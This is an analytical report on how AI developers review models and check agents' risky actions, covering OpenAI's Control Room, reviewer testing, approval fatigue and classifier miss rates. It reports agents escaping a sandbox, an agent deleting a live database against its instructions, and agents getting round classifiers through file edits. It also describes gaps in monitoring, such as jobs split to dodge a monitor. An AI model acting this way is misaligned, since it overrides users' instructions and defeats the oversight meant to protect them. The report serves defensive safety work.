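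According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, other guidelines call for several senior leaders to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists a guideline headed "Dissents (pre-mortems)". Premortems are a sensible choice, since the teams that used them in the torpedo experiment found more of the serious risks that the real project had missed.

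The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model enters each new stage of use. The table draws on the longer account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox, with no live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring | Repeated attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out |
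| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring | Tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can follow it, including replays of past coding work |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation | More safety tests, automated attacks and a second look at alerts from internal use; outside testers for the most capable models |

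The move to internal use deserves the most attention, because the model then leaves its sandbox and gains access to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. A mistake there could damage safeguards as well as customer data.

OpenAI is less definite about who checks the reviewers' decisions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria.

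OpenAI's older rules, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also apply. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting this framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

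These reviews are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### Control Room

Since November 2026, OpenAI has enforced part of its review with software called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. To run a model as an agent, a researcher must link the job to an approved safety case. The job gets an ID from Control Room and sends it with every request to a model. The servers check that the job still has permission before they answer. If a researcher or a monitoring program withdraws permission, the servers reject all further requests from that job.

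This takes up to 35 seconds because the servers temporarily store recent permissions instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed. The subscription company's approval step did the opposite when its password expired. Had it failed closed, the expired password would have stopped the work, and someone would soon have complained. Failing closed doesn't stop jobs that bypass the system, so OpenAI continually looks for models running outside it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

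The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the job. When an agent reached a public chatbot in September, a person began looking at the alert three minutes after it appeared, but the job ran for more than two hours after that. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for Control Room, and no figures on how often staff use it or how many stops were false alarms. CIOL adds that the research program can keep running after it loses access to the model, so a script that an agent has already started could presumably continue.

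Control Room can confirm that a safety case has approval but not that its argument is sound, so the Nimrod's safety case would presumably have passed that check.

### Other developers and the law

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable rules on paper. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since rewritten, that called for an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

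California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They don't need the state's approval to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois (with SB 315) have adopted similar approaches.

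In Europe, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company intends to meet both the code and SB 53. Before releasing a model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it may treat the model as having reached it. OpenAI reassesses the framework at least once a year.

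These duties apply only to very severe harm. OpenAI's definition includes risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Deleting one company's customer records would fall far below that threshold, as would most sycophantic advice. A developer can therefore meet its legal duties without reviewing the failures its customers are most likely to experience.

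### Outside assessors inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its safety work from within. Under the terms Mowshowitz describes, Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could work against the company without its safeguards detecting it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the tests OpenAI uses after training, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

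OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are for short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

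The assessors' narrow assignments also limit what they can find, a problem Boeing had when it analysed the sensor and the stabiliser separately. METR might find that a model learned to persist in one training run, and Transluce might find a gap in the later tests, without either seeing why the combination is dangerous. The assessors could reduce this risk with little effort by meeting regularly to compare findings, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules allow it.

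### Items that someone has to observe

OpenAI's rules set when reviews happen and who approves the result, but reviewers' methods mostly determine how many compound failures they find. Studies of pilots, nurses and engineers suggest several ways to improve those methods, though evidence from other fields is indirect.

A checklist for an AI test should be short, and each item should require an observation. An item such as "isolation: confirmed" is easy to answer automatically, as the first officer did in Madrid. It would be better for an engineer to try to open a website from every test machine and paste the result into the record. That could have exposed the mistaken internet connection behind Anthropic's three incidents. The Japanese experiment on pointing and calling gives some support for tying words to an action, although the task was very simple.

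This takes more time per item, so the list has to leave things out. In the experiments with pruned fault trees, even mechanics put too little weight on causes that had been left out. A team should therefore use the short list only for known conditions that someone can check, and search for unfamiliar hazards separately.

### Two lists before one discussion

For that search, two teams should each list hazards before seeing the other's list. The London warfarin workshops give a rough idea of the time this takes. Each had five participants, so the two-hour session took 10 person-hours and the six-hour session took 30, excluding facilitators and preparation. Reviewing a whole AI model would take far more time, but would probably still cost very little compared with training it.

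The teams should start from different material. One might work from a diagram of the system, and the other from past incidents and complaints. Otherwise both may overlook the same thing, as the warfarin teams overlooked family doctors.

When the teams merge their lists, they should record a reason before removing any hazard that only one team found. Hazards that are easy to spot are the most likely to appear on both lists, whereas an unusual combination may appear on only one, so concentrating on the shared hazards would often be a mistake.

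### Changes taken in pairs

A new model usually differs from the old one in several ways, and customers will use it under varied conditions. Reviewers can list these changes and conditions and consider them two at a time. Here are three invented pairs for a new version of the model behind the database agent.

| Pair | Possible failure | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works longer on hard tasks; some requests are impossible | It looks for a way around its permissions | Every command it tries during 50 impossible requests |
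| The agent works longer; it can leave notes for other agents | One agent passes a workaround to the rest | Whether supposedly separate agents share information |
| Training rewards answers that users like; the agent reports on its own work | It claims to have finished when it hasn't | Differences between its reports and the database log |

The last column matters as much as the first, since OpenAI's tests of the combined GPT-4o changes didn't measure sycophancy.

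Twelve changes and conditions form 66 pairs, which would take 11 hours to review at ten minutes each. The 220 triples would take almost 37 hours. Covering arrays can reduce the number of tests, but someone still has to decide what would count as a failure.

One or two conditions triggered most failures in the ordinary software that Kuhn and colleagues describe, so pairs are a reasonable place to start. The proportion may well be lower for AI. The right pairs are also easy to choose after an accident, and the first two in this table plainly draw heavily on the Hugging Face breach. A fair test would have reviewers fill in the table before a release, then count how many of the later failures it had included.

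### A register of assumptions

Every argument that a system is safe depends on assumptions, and some of them will stop being true. OpenAI says it records the conditions that would undermine its justification for a release. That record would be more useful if it also listed the event that would make each assumption false and the person who watches for it, as in these invented entries.

| Assumption | Evidence | Event that voids it | Who watches |
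|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines can't reach the internet | An engineer tried every machine on Monday | A change of network or test supplier | Network engineer |
| The model seldom recognises tests | The rate in the last version | Any further training | Head of testing |
| Someone reads each severe alert within 30 minutes | Last month's records | A holiday, or twice the usual number of alerts | Duty manager |

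A register like this can help with combinations that nobody predicted. If the test supplier changes in the same week that half the duty staff are on holiday, either event is enough to pause the work until someone checks the assumption it affects.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within seconds is a good candidate for such a register. If the register had listed "a test pilot takes more than ten seconds" as an event that voided the assumption, the 2012 simulator session would have reopened the analysis. People wrote that assumption down at the time, but nobody can register an assumption they don't realise they are making, such as the subscription company's belief that a large deletion always arrives as one command.

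The main cost is upkeep. An entry that nobody watches gives false assurance, so 15 maintained entries are probably better than 150 neglected ones.

### Who can stop the work, and when to review again

Somebody must have the authority to act on a review's findings, as staff in the Michigan intensive-care units did. Nobody knows how much that authority contributed to the results there.

OpenAI's plan to give several leaders a veto makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run, but also that someone will stop a safe one. Suppose three leaders each have a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run and a 5% chance of stopping a safe one. If they decide independently, at least one will stop the dangerous run 87.5% of the time, but they will also stop about 14% of safe runs. If all three rely on the same misleading safety case, they will tend to agree, and the chance of stopping the dangerous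 run could be close to 50%. Mowshowitz wants to extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, which might help because engineers often know things that are left out of the safety case.

When several leaders can each veto a release, each may also assume that another has read the evidence closely. A company could avoid this by naming one person who must write down beforehand which results would stop the release. That person needs information as well as authority, as OpenAI's response to the compromised service on 5 July showed.

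An approval should also lapse when the system changes, just as the Madrid crew needed to set the flaps again after returning for repairs. Removing something should count as a change too, as Anthropic's removal of an old workaround shows.

A full review after every change is impractical for a company that alters its software many times a day. The register can limit the work. If a change affects none of the assumptions in it, an engineer records that and continues. If it affects one, the team repeats the part of the review that depends on that assumption, and if it affects several, the team repeats the whole review. This relies on engineers recognising which assumptions a change affects, so someone should regularly check a random sample of the changes recorded as affecting none.

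OpenAI's current rule is looser. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its European report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities haven't changed materially, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exemption saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but people will often keep using the old model after the new one arrives.

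### Testing the reviewers

A developer can test its reviewers with seeded faults. If someone outside the review team plants 20 faults in a copy of the safety case and test records, and the reviewers find 12, their detection rate is 60%.

Twenty seeded faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 12 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If they find 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. A company would need about 80 seeded faults before the change and another 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%.

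The average can also hide the detection rate for compound faults, which matters most here. If ten of the 20 faults had a single cause and ten were compound, and the reviewers found nine single-cause faults and three compound ones, their detection rate for compound faults would be only 30%, with an interval of about 7% to 65%.

Experts can also plant compound faults, though these are harder to create. For example, one document could state that the monitor ignores jobs shorter than ten minutes, and another that the agent splits long jobs into five-minute pieces. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they hide the agent's work from the monitor. Experts might need days to write 20 convincing examples. They should plant the faults only in copies of the documents and keep a sealed list of them, so that nobody accidentally releases a system with a planted fault.

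Spreading the faults over many reviews is also better. Reviewers who expect 20 faults in one document will probably find a larger share than usual, as radiologists missed fewer cancers when half the images showed one. One or two faults in each of a dozen reviews would give a more realistic rate and might also keep reviewers alert.

With the detection rate, a company can work out how much reassurance to take from a review that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular serious fault. After a clean review with a 60% detection rate and no false alarms, the chance is

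(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

That calculation works only if the real fault is about as easy to find as the seeded ones. If the reviewers would find it 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. A good score also provides no evidence about kinds of fault that nobody has imagined, because nobody can plant them.

OpenAI has done something similar with a real incident, replaying the recorded activity from July to its improved monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was useful, but one success in one trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the detection rate. The engineers also already knew about this incident, so a stronger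 test would use unfamiliar incidents from other companies.

### Paperwork, self-grading and culture

Longer reviews can turn into paperwork. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, and adding a register, a table of pairs and a second list of hazards could easily produce a document just as long and useless. People with little time will fill in the forms first and think about the system if there is time left. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites an earlier Financial Times report that OpenAI's testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

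To keep the review useful, a company could drop any item that has gone a year without changing a decision or finding a fault, whether real or planted as a test. Items that guard against rare, catastrophic failures should be exempt, because they may find no real fault for decades and still be worthwhile. For these items, planted faults are almost the only way to tell whether reviewers are still checking.

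Mowshowitz has a different worry, that OpenAI's guidelines rely on listing risks. People can always list more risks and still omit the one that matters. Separate teams and premortems should help somewhat, but isolation, limited permissions and a quick way to stop an agent protect better against hazards that no list includes.

Developers also review their own safety work. OpenAI, for example, writes the safety cases, approves them and runs the software that checks for approval. An OpenAI proposal reported on 1 December 2026 would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI wants to define those levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders can't verify its published figures, which come from internal code.

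Outside assessors are the obvious remedy, and even with limited access they could usefully test the reviews with seeded faults. They could keep the list of faults and publish the detection rate without revealing how the model works. OpenAI could still influence the result by choosing which reviews to include, so the assessors should select the reviews at random.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI, argued in an October 2026 essay that rules fail without a safety culture. The history of surgical checklists is consistent with this. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect checklist use with little measurable benefit, and several of the programmes that worked best also trained teams to speak up. A leader with a veto may never use it if everyone knows the chief executive wants to launch.

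But rules can support culture. A nurse with written permission to stop a procedure needs less courage to do it. Rules also leave records that outsiders can examine, such as how often leaders have used their vetoes and why.

How a company treats people who raise concerns also matters. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and got no good answer.

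OpenAI has a rule that could help. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. If OpenAI published the number of proposals and refusals each year, outsiders could see whether employees use the rule and how often the group rejects proposals.

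## Designing checks before an AI agent's high-stakes actions

Reviewers have to anticipate the situations a model will meet when they assess it before release, but a check just before an action can cover the actual situation, including the exact command, the database it will change and the state of last night's backup. This helps with compound failures, because some of the contributing conditions will already be present.

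The drawback is that the check has to run often and fast. If an agent issues 300 commands a day and each check takes a minute, the checks add five hours.

Agents can't be relied on to check themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents deliberately vague instructions for routine operations work, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56–68% of runs, depending on the agent. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

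Someone or something else therefore has to do the checking, and there are three main options.

| Form of check | What it can see | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves | The request on the screen, and whatever they know about the company | They approve without reading, or the screen omits what matters |
| A rule in software blocks | Exact facts, such as the command's wording or the number of records | Nobody wrote a rule for this case, or the agent gets the same result another way |
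| A second AI model reviews | The user's request and the agent's commands, and sometimes their effects | It misjudges what the user allowed, or lacks a fact about the system |

### How often people say yes

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

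A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful person will approve at least 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they see a danger in it.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

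Adding a person's review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why they missed most of these commands even at the start. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic sells the product that did better, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

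### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, software shows an alert, which the doctor can override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020.

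Many of these overrides were probably sensible. The Saudi doctors' most common reasons, 60% of the total, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. If the reviewed cases were typical, about 1,080 overrides needed a change and nearly 33,000 did not. One combination of blood-thinning drugs produced half of all the alerts, so the hospital could have removed much of the burden by refining a single rule.

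Doctors may stop noticing the alerts that matter. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. It also cites a study in which overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, though the alerts may have become less useful over that period. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the true ones among the false.

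Approving requests without reading them can easily become a habit. Suppose a programmer gets 100 permission requests a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each one properly takes 15 seconds, or 25 minutes a day in total. If she stops reading, she saves that time immediately, while a dangerous request arrives only once every ten working days on average. By then she may have approved a thousand harmless requests that looked much the same. Even if she does read the dangerous one, she is more likely to miss the problem because such requests are so rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

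Some users go further and remove the check. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

### How well automated checks work

A software rule applies consistently, but it catches only what its author described. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several checks on 220 dangerous and 329 safe shell commands. A set of 22 simple patterns blocked none of the safe commands but missed most of the dangerous ones. The researchers' own system, also called CARE, did far better and took about two milliseconds on average. It also analyses a command's structure and the files it touches, and refers doubtful cases to a language model.

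Other rules test whether a command is valid. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, caught 95.8% of invalid commands this way and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. These checks can prevent many accidents, but a correctly typed command to delete the wrong customers would still pass. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that the permission rules built into a programming agent can block a named file or command but can't express a condition that depends on meaning, such as "never commit secrets".

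A second AI model can judge the meaning of an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The feature reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures for it.

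The table lists published results for these checks. The independent test of auto mode comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Check | Tested on | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 549 shell commands | 82.7% | 0% |
| CARE | The same commands | 24.1% | 0.9% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety model | The same commands | 17.7% | 45.9% |
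| Claude Code auto mode, Anthropic's test | 52 real harmful actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode, independent test | 160 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's own tests | 9.7% | Not reported, but it approves 99.1% of requests |

Only the first three rows come from the same test, so the table can't show which product is best. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise because it represents nine of 52 actions, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 30%.

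The two results for auto mode differ mainly because the tasks differ, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, but both point to a weakness in judging what the user has approved. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Ambiguous instructions make that mistake more likely. The independent test also found that the classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which agents sometimes used to get the same result as a dangerous command. With those edits included, auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions.

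Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, auto mode at Anthropic's published rates would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so five alarms in six would be false. Granite Guardian would stop about 82 harmful actions and nearly 46,000 harmless ones. If a person had to review every alarm, the company's fatigue problem would soon return. Auto mode avoids some of this review by giving the agent the reason for a refusal, so the agent can try something safer. The user is asked to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

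### Checking what a command does

All the checks in that table judge a command mostly by its text, but the same text can do different things on different computers. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection. Caper records which files changed, shows a summary to a second model, and undoes the changes if that model rejects the command.

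In one test, a user asked an agent to run a routine database migration. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper detected the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with hidden damage of this general kind and paired each with a harmless task that used the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no check, 62.7% with auto mode, and 7.8% with Caper. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks, and Caper blocked 1.0%. The researchers designed these tasks to show the weakness that Caper addresses, so Caper's advantage in ordinary use is probably smaller.

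Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox. A company's live database usually runs on another server, so the company would need a realistic copy of it for the trial run. Seeing one command's effects doesn't reveal harm that builds up over several commands. *StepGuard* (2026) found that 17.5% of 268 unsafe cases that a guard model missed involved risk spreading over several steps.

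### The PocketOS deletion

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent made by Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. A similar case in April 2026 is better documented. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups.

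The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent did this despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

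Several conditions turned this mistake into a disaster. The agent found an access token that the company hadn't realised could delete live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The volume was therefore a common cause of failure for both.

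An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back, but cautions that some details come from the agent's own account.

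The most dependable check would have been a rule in Railway's software that held deleted volumes for a few days, or refused to erase a volume together with its only backups. Either rule would have worked whatever the agent believed it was doing. A token limited to the staging environment would also have stopped this deletion. A second model might well have blocked the deletion because nobody had asked for it, but the published miss rates are too high to rely on one for an action like this. A person who saw only the volume's ID might easily have approved it. Stopping the agent afterwards would have been too slow, even with OpenAI's Control Room, which can take 35 seconds.

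The usual checklist item, "backup completed", would have passed. Restoring the backup to a different server might not have exposed the problem either, because the copy was probably fine. Someone also needed to ask whether the backup would survive if the volume were lost.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) offers some evidence that software rules can stop actions that written instructions may not. In one test, an agent tried to run a forbidden command that clears a calendar system, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A software gate blocked all seven attempts. Across the experiment, the gate blocked requests in only five of 90 steps. Without the gate, agents given neutral instructions crossed a boundary in four of 60 runs, so most runs would have been safe anyway.

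### Five acceptable answers and an unsafe deletion

Suppose the subscription company has fixed its approval step to count all the records in a job. Late on the Friday afternoon before a Monday public holiday, a manager asks the database agent to delete all closed accounts. The agent finds 5,000, about as many as she expected. The company's software requires answers to five questions before the agent can continue.

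| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the deletion reversible? | Yes. The company made a full backup at 2 a.m. today and will keep it for four days |
| Did anyone restore the backup in a test today? | Yes. An engineer restored it to a separate server, and nothing was missing |
| Is the target the live (production) database? | Yes, as the manager intended |
| Does the instruction cover it? | Yes. All 5,000 accounts have the status "closed" |
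| What else has changed? | On Monday, the company cut the backup period from seven days to four. On Wednesday, the billing team began marking accounts "closed" once customers had paid for the year |

Every answer is true and looks acceptable on its own. Keeping backups for four days covers an ordinary weekend, and the billing team understands its own label. But 700 of the 5,000 accounts now belong to paying customers, and the Friday backup expires at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, before the staff return at 9 a.m. All the remaining backups date from after the deletion, so the deleted records cannot be recovered.

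The loss happened only because the new label, the shorter backup period and the holiday coincided. If the backup period had still been seven days, or if it had been an ordinary weekend, the staff could still have restored the accounts.

One remedy is to compare the answers with each other. For example, the company could allow a large deletion only if the last good backup will survive until the end of the next full working day. In this case, that day ends at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, 15 hours after the backup expires, so the software would stop the deletion. It wouldn't need any information about the billing team's label. The rule would still allow the same deletion on an ordinary weekend.

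That rule works only because someone thought of the connection between backups and holidays. A more general rule could stop any large deletion when two or more relevant conditions have changed in the past week. Suppose the company tracks five conditions, each with an independent 10% chance of having changed in that time. A rule triggered by any one change would stop 41% of large deletions, and people would soon start overriding it. Requiring two changes would reduce that to about 8%. This rule would miss dangers that involve only one recent change, so the company would still need other protection.

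The company could also ask a person to approve the deletion and show them more than the question "Delete 5,000 closed accounts?" If the screen displayed ten randomly chosen accounts with the date of each customer's last payment, there would be a 78% chance that at least one belonged to a paying customer, or 95% with 20 accounts. The approver would still have to notice the recent payment, and would be more likely to if such requests arrived twice a month rather than forty times a day.

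Limiting how many records the agent can delete would reduce the damage even if everyone missed the mistake. Suppose the agent may delete only 100 accounts, then must wait for a full working day without complaints before it deletes the rest. About 14 of the first 100 accounts would belong to paying customers, and some of those customers would probably complain on Tuesday. The company might lose 14 customers' records instead of 700. The database should enforce the limit across all the agent's jobs, so that the agent can't get around it by splitting the work into batches.

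Hiding all 700 accounts in the database for ten working days before deleting them would protect them. Customers who couldn't log in would complain, whereas a waiting period that left the accounts visible would give nobody a reason to look. The agent must not have permission to empty the holding area, and the hidden records must not depend on the four-day backups. The company would also need an exception for customers who have a legal right to prompt deletion of their data.

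The delay depends less than the other measures on anyone predicting the combination of failures, but it works only for actions that the company can hold back or reverse. If the agent emails 5,000 customers to say that their accounts have closed, nobody can recall the messages. The company could, however, hold the emails in a queue for an hour first, or send 50 and wait for replies before sending the rest.
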